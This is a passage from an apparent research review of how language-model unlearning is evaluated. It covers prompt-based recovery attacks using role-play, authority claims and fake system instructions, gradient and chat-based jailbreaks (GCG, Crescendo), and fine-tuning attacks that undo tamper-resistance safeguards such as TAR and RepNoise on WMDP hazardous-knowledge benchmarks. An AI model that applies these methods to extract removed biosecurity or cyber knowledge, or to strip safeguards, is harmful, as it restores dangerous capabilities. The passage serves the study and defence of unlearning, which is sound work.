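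Algorithms that teach a model to refuse perform differently on multiple-choice and free-form questions. As a group, they look weak on multiple choice, because a model trained to refuse still gives one of the letters the highest score. Their results varied much more on free-form questions, where the best of them was DPO, which trains on pairs of answers with the refusal marked as preferred. The free-form result is more relevant for a hosted service, since a refusal may be all the company wants. For released weights, the multiple-choice result matters more because it shows that the knowledge is still in the model.

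The test format also affects how well a model seems to have kept its other abilities. Fan and colleagues measured these abilities with three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and two that require written answers: IFEval, on following instructions, and GSM8K, on maths problems. NPO and RMU had similar averages on the multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse on the written ones. TAR, a version of RMU designed to withstand tampering, also lost a lot of ability on the written tests. DPO did no better than the gradient-ascent family on MMLU but stayed close to the original model on IFEval and GSM8K. MMLU scores alone would not have shown DPO's main advantage or NPO's main drawback.

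### Reaching a fact through other facts

A user may reach a fact without asking for it directly. Maharjan and Liu tested this by describing a person instead of naming him. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that take several steps of reasoning. Earlier benchmarks mostly used chains, in which the answer to one question supplies the subject of the next, while this paper uses six structures. Invented questions about one fact, that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, show how they differ.

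| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Chain | In which country was Marie Curie born? |
| General rule | Anyone born in Poland's capital may enter a contest. May Marie Curie enter? |
| Other name | Where was Maria Skłodowska born? |
| Shared feature | In which city were Marie Curie and Benoit Mandelbrot both born? |
| Elimination | Marie Curie was born in a capital on the Vistula or the Seine, but not on the Seine. Which one? |
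| Failed consequence | A register lists only people born outside Poland. Could Marie Curie be on it? |

GPT-4o wrote the questions from facts in a general-knowledge dataset and the Harry Potter books, under instructions not to mention the fact to be forgotten. Other language models checked that each question broke down into the intended steps and had a single answer. Qian and colleagues then measured the share of the original accuracy that the model had lost:

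loss = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning)/(accuracy before).

They call this forget quality, but it is unrelated to TOFU's p-value of the same name. The table gives the loss in per cent for four of their six algorithms. The task vector method, the only new one here, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the target and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

| Model and algorithm | Direct | Chain | Failed consequence | Elimination |
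|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, gradient ascent | 17.6 | 34.1 | 55.5 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, NPO | 58.9 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, task vectors | 69.0 | 76.8 | 52.1 | 31.6 |
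| Qwen3-32B, RMU | 50.7 | 49.4 | 33.6 | 29.5 |

NPO and task vectors look fairly good on direct questions and chains, but on both models they removed much less knowledge when the question required reasoning by elimination or from a failed consequence. A benchmark that added only chains would have revealed little of this weakness. Qwen3-32B is four times the size of the Qwen model in ShadowBench, so the weakness is not confined to the smallest models.

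Some of the figures are hard to explain as forgetting. After RMU, Llama's accuracy fell by 22% on direct questions and 81% on elimination questions. A model that still gives a fact when asked directly has not lost it, so RMU may have damaged Llama's ability to handle elimination questions. Another algorithm, which shifts the model's attention away from important words, raised Llama's accuracy on general-rule questions by more than half. Asking the same six kinds of question about facts that nobody tried to remove would distinguish the loss of a fact from a change in reasoning.

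A model may also answer these questions correctly by guessing. There are far fewer countries than cities, so the answer to a chain question is often easier to guess than the fact it depends on. Someone who knows European rivers but nothing about Curie can solve the elimination question about her. Qian and colleagues compare each unlearned model only with its original, which doesn't show how many of these questions a model that never learned the fact could answer.

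They also tried sampling. Many tests take the most probable answer, but a chatbot usually draws its words at random according to their probabilities. When Qian and colleagues sampled answers from the Llama model after RMU, it gave the right answer to 73.5% of the direct questions it had seemed to forget, and 76.3% of the multi-step ones. A test-bed has to fix the number of samples, because luck adds up. If a model has a 5% chance of giving the right answer each time, the chance that at least one of 20 samples is right is

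1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The reference model should get the same number of attempts.

### Prompts written to draw the fact out

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested a wider range of prompts on TOFU in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026). They summarised the paper in a Microsoft Research post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026). eSecurity Planet reported that they had recovered supposedly forgotten facts "in up to 84.3% of tests" (*Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts*, 1 December 2026).

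Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 invented authors and used four algorithms to unlearn two of them, who account for 40 questions. A second language model then wrote prompts around each question in eight styles, including role-play, claims of special authority, imitation system instructions, hypotheticals and text completion. If a prompt failed, the second model rewrote it and tried again. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

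| Model | TOFU forget quality | Average recovery | Lowest and highest style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |

Every algorithm passes TOFU's statistical test, but none brings recovery far below the original model's 87.5%. This seems to clearly show suppression, and some of the responses support it. The NPO model repeated almost word for word a long training sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his style. The AltPO model named the French literary prize that another author had won. A model that had never read about these people would be very unlikely to produce either response.

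But 84.3% is not the share of facts that RMU left in the model, because a model could guess some of the answers. Gupta and colleagues used a model that never learned about the two authors to calculate forget quality, but they don't give a recovery score for such a model. Their main example of a recovery is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, Kuwait City, which that kind of model could guess from his surname.

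The judge also makes mistakes. The SimNPO model said that Al-Kuwaiti's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The judge still scored the response 0.739, well over the threshold. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge had counted seven of the ten as recoveries, and two of those were false. The ten were chosen to cover different cases, so they don't give an error rate, but a judge with this fault would also credit a reference model with many recoveries. Rewriting each failed prompt gives the judge more chances to count a false recovery.

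It is also unclear how much the clever prompts contributed. Recovery was already between 77.5% and 82.5% with the plainest style, which more or less tells the model to answer from its training data. The contrast between high forget quality and high recovery may therefore come largely from the difference in measures, since forget quality is based on probabilities and recovery on written answers. Forget quality is also a weak test with only 40 questions. Gupta and colleagues could settle this by running the same judge on ordinary questions, for both the unlearned models and the reference.

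One of the study's results suggests that guessing is not the whole explanation. Guessable facts should leak from every model, yet the judge's scores for the same prompt style and question correlated at only −0.02 to 0.29 between algorithms. Some of that disagreement may be noise in the judge. On balance, the study shows that all of these models could pass TOFU's test and that at least some of them still held particular facts, but how many facts they held is unknown.

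The same 40 questions produced far fewer recoveries in seven other languages, 33 out of 1,116 (just under 3%). Gupta and colleagues scored these responses by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer, and they didn't check the threshold against human judgment. For all four algorithms, the rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the correct answers were in English, a right answer in Arabic script would share almost no words with them. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that the unlearning carried over to other languages.

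Gupta and colleagues also tried two methods that work through the prompt without changing the weights. One of them learns a short prefix, and its forget quality fell from 0.266 with two authors to forget to 0.001 with twenty. The model's average truth ratio hardly changed (0.717 and 0.723), so much of the fall, which they treat as a collapse, probably reflects the greater power of a test with ten times as many questions.

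### Losses that broad tests hide

MMLU is a poor instrument for finding damage near the target because it covers so much else. Suppose that its 57 subjects had equal weight and that unlearning biology drove two of them from 75% down to chance. The average would fall by

2 · (75 − 25)/57 ≈ 1.8 points,

which most papers would call a small cost. RMU's effect on virology and computer security, in Li and colleagues' results, was a loss of this kind. The subject scores reveal it, but even MMLU's virology questions are broad compared with the specialist knowledge of a working microbiologist.

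Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, call such losses "knowledge holes", meaning that unlearning removes harmless knowledge and standard benchmarks don't detect the loss. They look for holes by generating test questions, some closely related to the removed content and some less so. A fixed benchmark can only find the holes its writers anticipated, and developers can tune an algorithm to avoid those. Hubble's Keep set detects a narrower kind of damage, the loss of knowledge about invented people whose biographies resemble the ones to be removed.

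*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), as Diamant and colleagues describe it, tests the overlap by combining a question about the forget set and one about the retain set in a single prompt. A model that has lost only the target knowledge should still answer the harmless retain-set question. A model that has learned to refuse prompts on the subject may refuse both questions, and one that has learned to scramble its activations may get both wrong. An algorithm could therefore do well on each set separately and still fail this test. The test is useful because real requests often mix the two, but a failure doesn't show whether the model has lost the harmless knowledge or the forget-set question interfered with its answer. Asking only harmless questions close to the target avoids that ambiguity.

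### WMDP++

Diamant and colleagues extended WMDP into WMDP++, which adds both harmless questions near the target and stronger prompts meant to extract the target. They used GPT-5.2 to sort the WMDP questions into 25 categories in biology and 25 in cybersecurity, then had it write four harmless questions for each category, for a total of 100 boundary questions per subject. The boundary questions in biology cover topics such as the structure and evolutionary history of microbes and the principles of diagnosis.

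The stronger prompts came from three attack methods. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a token string that makes the wanted answer more likely, so it needs the weights. DIA and Crescendo need only a chat interface and use another language model to write and refine the prompts. "Strongest attack" in the tables is the model's accuracy under whichever of the three worked best. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and "related MMLU" covers only the MMLU subjects nearest to the target. OrthoGrad removes from each forgetting step the part that would conflict with the retain set.

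**Biology**

| Model and algorithm | WMDP, asked directly | Strongest attack | MMLU | Related MMLU | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 54.2 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 62.1 | 38 |
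| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

**Cybersecurity**

| Model and algorithm | WMDP, asked directly | Strongest attack | MMLU | Related MMLU | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
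| Llama-3-8B, original | 44.4 | – | 60.1 | 55.5 | 97 |
| RMU | 26.6 | 26.6 | 23.0 | 25.5 | 25 |
| ELM | 30.2 | 32.8 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 38 |
| NPO | 36.2 | 41.7 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 77 |
| SimNPO | 27.6 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 29.0 | 35 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.6 | 40.0 | 41.1 | 29.0 | 57 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 41.8 | – | 58.7 | 56.5 | 96 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 31.8 | 57.6 | 52.0 | 46 |
| ELM | 29.3 | 34.9 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 35 |
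| NPO | 32.5 | 36.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 | 56 |
| SimNPO | 34.0 | 33.5 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 62 |
| OrthoGrad | 25.0 | 34.5 | 44.1 | 29.5 | 30 |

When asked directly, the Llama models unlearned with RMU and SimNPO scored almost the same on biology questions, 25.0% and 26.1%. Under the strongest attack, the RMU model rose to 28.1% and the SimNPO model to 60.1%, recovering about four-fifths of what SimNPO had seemed to remove. OrthoGrad resisted attack slightly less well than SimNPO. GCG produced nearly all of the recovery. The two chat-based attacks left the SimNPO and OrthoGrad models at about 25%, so a developer who tried only those attacks would have thought both models safe.

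RMU got a good result on Llama, but it also cut MMLU accuracy from 60% to 40% and halved accuracy on the related subjects. In cybersecurity, the RMU model scored 23% on MMLU, so it can no longer do multiple-choice tests of any kind. It had the lowest score under attack of any model in the cybersecurity table, but an attack can't draw answers from a model that no longer works. RMU can do better than this, since Fan and colleagues' run on a Llama-3-8B model kept MMLU at 60% with about as much forgetting.

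Fan and colleagues also ran an improved version of GCG on their models and got the reverse ranking, with NPO and SimNPO generally resisting the attack better than RMU. They suspect that the NPO and SimNPO models had lost some of their ability to express their knowledge. This fits the results on Llama-3-8B, where whichever of RMU and NPO resisted better in each study also had the lower MMLU score. But damage can't fully explain resistance, because SimNPO had the lowest MMLU score of the Llama biology models in Diamant and colleagues' study and the attack still recovered most of its knowledge. In biology on Zephyr, RMU did the least damage to MMLU and also resisted best, at 36.4%, which makes this result better evidence for RMU than the Llama one.

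The column for the strongest attack needs a correction. SimNPO on Zephyr scored 45.6% on biology when asked directly and 41.4% under the "strongest" attack. An attacker can always ask directly, so the plain question belongs in the maximum:

worst case = max(direct, each kind of context, each attack).

This raises SimNPO's figure on Zephyr from 41.4% to 45.6% in biology and from 33.5% to 34.0% in cybersecurity. A maximum also tends to rise as methods are added, so researchers should apply the same methods to every algorithm and to a reference model.

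An attack can supply the knowledge it is supposed to extract. Diamant and colleagues dropped a fourth method, PAIR, because the language model that wrote its prompts revealed the answers in them. They could filter out prompts that stated the answer, but not those that only hinted at it.

Diamant and colleagues also put sets of questions with answers before each WMDP question, which produced the suspicious scores of 24.67%. They conclude that such context generally fails to recover the knowledge. A better reading is that most of the unlearned models stopped working in that format. SimNPO on Zephyr, for example, answered 67% of the boundary questions in biology correctly when each was asked alone, but exactly 25% when other boundary questions came first. The original models handled the extra questions easily. A student who asks an unlearned model several biology questions in a row might well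 run into this failure, which can't be detected by a benchmark that presents each question separately.

With ELM on Zephyr, by contrast, the WMDP biology score rose from 26.6% to 39.7% when other WMDP questions came first, to 47.1% when boundary questions did, and to 55.8% when school and college biology questions from MMLU did. The last score required no hostile prompt, yet it is higher than the 54.1% from the strongest attack and should replace it as the worst case. Accuracy on the boundary questions also rose, from 28% to 93%, when other boundary questions came first. ELM had therefore suppressed both the hazardous knowledge and the harmless knowledge around it, and a few ordinary exam questions restored much of both.

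**Boundary knowledge.** RMU on Zephyr shows most clearly what MMLU can hide. The MMLU average fell by one point, from 58.7% to 57.6%, and the related subjects by three, but boundary accuracy fell from 98% to 47%. The boundary score had further to fall, so the share of above-chance accuracy lost is a fairer comparison:

(98 − 47)/(98 − 25) ≈ 70%,

against 6% for the related subjects and 3% for MMLU as a whole. The other algorithms did no better in biology. None of them brought the direct WMDP score below 35% while keeping boundary accuracy above 48%. SimNPO on Zephyr kept 67%, but only because it removed much less of the target.

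With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. A fall from 98% to 47% is far larger than that, but the gap between NPO's 26% and ELM's 28% on Zephyr is too small to show a real difference between the methods.

The quality of the questions is a bigger worry. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set for relevance, correctness and safety, but only language models checked the biology set, including the model that wrote it. Some biology questions may therefore be wrong, or may test knowledge that unlearning is supposed to remove, in which case a model's failure to answer them would be a success.

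The questions are also suspiciously easy. GPT-5.2 was told to write PhD-level questions, yet the original Llama-3-8B got all 100 biology questions right, while scoring only 74.7% on high-school and college biology. Perhaps the right answers stand out, for instance by being longer or more precise than the others, as they often do in WMDP. The unlearned models might then have lost the ability to spot them as well as some knowledge of biology. Removing every question that a model can answer from the options alone, as O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP, would test this.

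The scores also don't show the best each algorithm can do. Diamant and colleagues chose their settings using the direct WMDP score and MMLU, and for most of the Zephyr models they used weights other researchers had published. None of the tuning accounted for boundary accuracy or resistance to attack, so different settings might protect both better. The results do show what to expect when developers tune in the usual way.

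Nobody yet knows what boundary score an unlearned model should have. A model that had never read about dangerous viruses would probably miss some of the harmless questions too, since the same papers cover both. Diamant and colleagues had no such model to compare with Llama or Zephyr. Running their biology questions on Deep Ignorance's filtered and unfiltered models would give a first estimate of the expected loss, but it would probably be too high because those filters were so broad.

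## Measuring how much retraining brings the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an unlearned model can train it further, and a relearning test measures how much of the target knowledge this brings back. A researcher trains the model for a set number of steps, testing it on the target knowledge at intervals, and records how far its score rises. The result doesn't predict how well the model will resist adversarial prompts. In *REBEL* (2026), NPO and SimNPO had similar relearning curves on WMDP, but adversarial prompts succeeded far more often against NPO.

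### Old knowledge or new learning

Because this training can also teach the facts afresh, one has to compare the result with a reference model's. In an invented example, 200 steps of training on the forget set take an unlearned model from 27% to 52% on the target questions, and a reference model from 28% to 40%. If *a*(*n*) is a model's accuracy after *n* steps, the evidence for surviving knowledge is the difference

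*E*(*n*) = *a*(unlearned, *n*) − *a*(reference, *n*),

which is 12 points here, about half of the 25-point rise.

This comparison assumes that the two models are equally able to learn. Unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it learns slowly, which would make it look resistant to retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports results for versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned WMDP and were then given a modest amount of further training. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. A test-bed should therefore measure general ability alongside relearning. It could also train both models on a harmless subject that neither knows, to see whether they learn at the same speed.

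Some recent tests take few of these precautions. In its relearning test, *BLADE* (2026) trained unlearned TOFU models on the forget set for one epoch, with one learning rate and one random seed, and reported the percentage fall in a combined score. Its own algorithm and a rival both did badly. The fall alone doesn't show whether the facts had survived unlearning or the training had taught them again.

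Without a reference model, a researcher can still avoid much of the confusion by training on some of the removed facts and testing on others.

### Deeb and Roger's test

Deeb and Roger built their test on facts that reveal almost nothing about one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The procedure has four steps:

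1. Make the model unlearn the whole collection of facts.
2. Split the collection at random into a training part, *T*, and a test part, *V*.
3. Train the unlearned model on *T*.
4. Ask it about *V*.

The answers to *V* can't be inferred from *T*. But the algorithm was meant to remove both parts, so if it only made the model suppress facts of this kind, training on *T* may also undo that suppression for *V*. A high score on *V* after this training means that the facts were still in the weights.

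Deeb and Roger made four datasets, each split into five parts of 157 questions. They trained on four parts (628 questions) and tested on the fifth, and did this twice with a different test part each time.

| Dataset | What the model should forget | Where it learned this | Material to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | The years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Five groups of academic subjects with little in common | Pretraining | Five other groups of subjects |
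| WMDP-Deduped | 785 questions on biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Random birth years of people with invented names | Fine-tuning | Some MMLU subjects |

Many WMDP questions overlap. One pair asks about the same program in the same model of car, and others test a single skill with different numbers. Deeb and Roger therefore removed all questions that looked similar, which left 785 of 3,260, though they say that most of the discarded questions were probably fine.

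They mainly used Llama-3-8B and three algorithms: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The models unlearned the facts as plain sentences, while the later training and the test used multiple-choice questions. This makes it less likely that an algorithm passes by suppressing one format. Deeb and Roger considered mainly models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the material to keep. Their measure was

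recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after training on *T*) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after training on *T*).

The original model gets the same training because practice with multiple-choice questions could raise its score too.

For all three pretrained datasets and all three algorithms, the recovery rate was above 88%. That figure includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean 61.6%, and the share of above-chance accuracy that returned would be

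(61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25) ≈ 81%.

The correction doesn't change the conclusion that most of the knowledge had survived. With two test parts of 157 questions each, sampling error is at most about 5.5 percentage points either way. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, and training on *T* still brought back most of the forgotten years. They also recovered most of the accuracy lost by the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published with WMDP.

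### Facts learned in fine-tuning

The result was different on Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger also ran the same retraining on a model that had never been trained on any of the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. If the original model could give nearly all the birthdays correctly, that score corresponds to a recovery rate of about 31%. By this test, gradient difference and training on wrong answers came close to removing the birthdays.

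Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial, easily reversed changes to a model. If so, TOFU will make some algorithms look more robust than they would be on pretrained knowledge.

The evidence comes from one dataset, Random Birthdays, and a small mistake in an earlier version had reversed the result. That version listed a few names more than once with different birthdays, and the "unlearned" facts came back. Deeb and Roger found the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and when they replaced them, most of the recovery disappeared.

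Random Birthdays also differs from the other datasets in two ways, because its facts are both invented and learned through fine-tuning. A model has to memorize each invented birthday separately, so the birthdays might be easier to remove, and training on some of them might do little to bring back the rest. The Years dataset is some evidence against this explanation, because exact years are nearly as unrelated to one another as birthdays, yet they came back about as fully as the WMDP and MMLU facts. Hubble could settle the question, since its models learned invented biographies during pretraining. If a researcher unlearned those biographies and then trained on half of them, a high recovery rate on the other half would suggest that fine-tuning explains the difference.

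### The case for the test and the objections to it

Deeb and Roger argue for testing by retraining because nobody can try every prompt. They point out that RMU resisted many automated attacks before people broke it with handwritten ones. Training on *T* doesn't depend on finding the right words, because it pushes the model towards giving answers of the relevant kind. Since the facts are independent, a researcher can train on hundreds of them without teaching the model the rest. In an ordinary relearning test, a long training run risks teaching the model the answers, while a short one may miss knowledge that is harder to reach.

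They tried to make the test fail on a model that certainly contained the facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays until it answered 98% correctly, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning algorithm on the second half. The retain set contained other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Training on *T* quickly restored accuracy on the hidden ones to 83%. This is good evidence that the test can find selectively hidden facts, although a model may hide facts differently when its layers haven't been frozen this way.

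The test may be too strict for a connected subject such as the plot of a novel, where each event makes others easier to guess. Even if unlearning had removed the plot cleanly, the model might recover it quickly from a little related text. This is much less likely with exact years, because retraining on other events can't reveal a year that the weights don't contain. If retraining on a few hundred examples leads a model to answer other questions correctly, information about those answers must have remained in the weights, which matters to anyone releasing them.

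More seriously, a model could pass the test while still holding the facts. Deeb and Roger concede that if an algorithm hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not uncover the others. A developer could also train a model to answer only when the prompt contains a password, and someone without the password might never find the knowledge by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger argue that their test works well for current algorithms. A future algorithm designed to pass it would have to be checked with other tests as well.

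The test also requires independent facts, which limits what it can cover. Deeb and Roger say that the ability to write code would be very hard to divide into parts that don't help with each other. The same is probably true of much of the practical skill needed for a dangerous laboratory procedure. For these capabilities, a reference model is the better remedy, despite its cost.

### How small choices changed the verdict on durable safeguards

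A relearning test can also miss knowledge because the researcher retrained the model badly. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two methods whose developers had reported that they resist fine-tuning. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. TAR first unlearns the target and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues tested the developers' released models, mostly with the kinds of attack that the original papers covered.

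Qi and colleagues began by repeating the developers' tests with different random seeds. TAR's developers had reported that WMDP biology accuracy stayed near 25% after two fine-tuning set-ups and reached about 45% after a third. Qi and colleagues ran each set-up five times. The published numbers fell within the range they found, but the highest accuracy in each set-up exceeded 60%, close to that of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RepNoise's developers had switched off shuffling of the training data, so their test had no randomness. With shuffling on, the worst of five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three learning rates.

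The attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library. Against TAR, they also raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it later, and accuracy came back reliably. TAR had made the loss jump in the first few steps, and the more gradual start mostly prevented this. So some of TAR's resistance came from unstable training rather than missing knowledge. TAR's developers had found that it largely failed against LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed, but they hadn't emphasised this in their claims.

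Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned TAR's model on its retain set, the biology text it was meant to keep, and largely restored its WMDP score. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful behaviour. Like O'Brien and colleagues' training on Wikipedia text, these tests largely avoid reteaching the unlearning target. TAR's retain set covers a neighbouring subject, so training on it may have helped the model on WMDP, but that is unlikely to explain why the score returned to near its original level.

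Even changing the wording around a question affected the score. The first version of TAR's model scored near 25% in WMDP's standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues used Llama-3's chat format and read the answer from the full response. The second version didn't have this weakness, but it responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

TAR's main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same method and dataset with different settings. An average can hide a complete failure of the defense. If 27 attacks left accuracy at 25% and one restored it to 65%, the mean would be 26.4%, even though an attacker needs only one that works. Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to a safe's rating, which might certify that the safe resists an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model should similarly specify the kinds of attack and the amount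 of training it covers.

### What a protocol has to fix

| Choice | What to decide and report |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether it is the forget set, independent facts or unrelated text, and how much of it |
| Length | The number of steps and texts per step, with scores at regular intervals |
| Learning rate | The range searched, including how the rate rises and falls during training |
| Software | The optimiser, the training code and their versions |
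| Weights updated | All the weights, a small added set, or both in separate runs |
| Seeds | The number of runs, with the worst result as well as the average |
| Stopping point | The step count or score at which the test ends, chosen before the runs |
| Questions | The prompt format and the rule for reading an answer |

Retraining has to be tried at several learning rates because a low one may recover nothing within the budget and a high one may break the model. The range is wide enough if the best rate falls inside it, with slower recovery at both lower and higher rates. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and recorded accuracy after each of six passes through the data. They had to search more extensively with RepNoise, but eventually recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

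Searching for the best retraining setting also inflates the score slightly, as it does when researchers tune unlearning algorithms. When a model guesses on 314 questions, its score has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If Deeb and Roger's 36 combinations of learning rate and pass were independent, the best would score about five points above chance on average. That may explain why a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2%. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting the score on another, or by giving the reference model the same search.

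Many papers compare unlearned models by how much their accuracy rises during relearning, but the rise depends on where each model started. If one model goes from 25% to 50% and another from 45% to 50%, the rises are 25 points and 5 points, even though both models end with the same accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes a fairer comparison using Deeb and Roger's test. The researchers saved each model after every pass of unlearning, up to a fixed amount of general damage, and ran the test on every saved copy. They then compared copies that had nearly the same accuracy before relearning. Models unlearned with the researchers' addition to the algorithm still recovered less accuracy, so the addition's advantage didn't come from a different starting point.

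### A tamper-resistance benchmark on Inspect

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, offer a standard version of such a test. They built it on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating language models, so that researchers can add models, questions and attacks through a configuration file. The standard run fine-tunes all of a model's weights for 500 steps and tests the model every 100 steps. At step *t* it gets the score

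*S*(*t*) = (1 − accuracy on WMDP biology) × (average accuracy on three general benchmarks),

and the tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over the *T* steps of the run. The published values are below 1, so they appear to be averages over the run:

TRI = (1/*T*) ∫ *S*(*t*) d*t*.

Dahlgren and Muhamed use an integral because a model that lasts 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state. They multiply safety by usefulness at each step so that a model can't do well by being safe at some steps and useful at others.

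The metric rewards a model for being useful and bad at WMDP throughout the run, which isn't quite the same as resisting change. A model with 60% general accuracy and 50% on WMDP scores 0.30, and so does a model with 40% general accuracy that stays at chance on WMDP:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30.

A model with a high score may never have had any safeguard. Of the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, the two highest scorers were Phi-3-Mini (0.358) and Qwen3-1.7B (0.334), both small models without added tamper defences. Qwen3-1.7B also scored higher than the 4B version, perhaps because it knew less biology to begin with. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's carefully chosen training data may have had an effect like filtering. Measuring an unlearning algorithm's contribution therefore requires comparing a model's score with its score before unlearning.

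TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. On average, it answered only about 8% of WMDP questions correctly (an error rate of 91.7%), and its general accuracy was 14.4%. Both accuracies are well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Since TAR did badly on harmless and hazardous questions alike, it probably often failed to give a valid answer. The product is correctly low for such a model, whereas the WMDP error rate alone would make it look extremely safe.

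A score based on 100 questions per benchmark also has a margin of error of up to about ten points at each step, so the gap between Llama-3.2-3B (0.320) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.316) means little. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that scores stayed stable when they varied the attack settings, but TAR behaved quite differently across seeds in Qi and colleagues' runs, so each new defence needs its own check. The benchmark is most useful for its curves, which show separately when knowledge returns and when the model breaks.

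### Suppressing medicine during pretraining

In a recent comparison, the method that best resisted retraining intervened much earlier, during pretraining. In *DETER* (November 2026), Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi of EPFL pretrained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They scored documents in a body of educational web text for medical content and removed the highest-scoring ones, which made up 20% of the tokens. They then used the most medical of these documents as negative examples, taking one step of gradient ascent on them after every 50 ordinary training steps. This added about 2% to the compute.

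Suppression and ordinary training used separate records of past gradients. When they shared one, the models looked much worse at medicine after pretraining, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. How badly a model did at medicine after pretraining was therefore a poor guide to how well the suppression would withstand fine-tuning.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed. They counted how many fine-tuning tokens it took for the model to predict unseen papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered text. For each model they searched for the learning rate that reached this level fastest, and averaged the results over three fine-tuning seeds. Each step used 40,960 tokens. The table gives the results at 1.03 billion parameters.

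| Method | Tokens to reach the unfiltered model's loss | Approximate steps | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 2.5 | 0.0005% |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 4 | 0.0007% |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 6 | 0.001% |
| Filtering and suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 51 | 0.01% |

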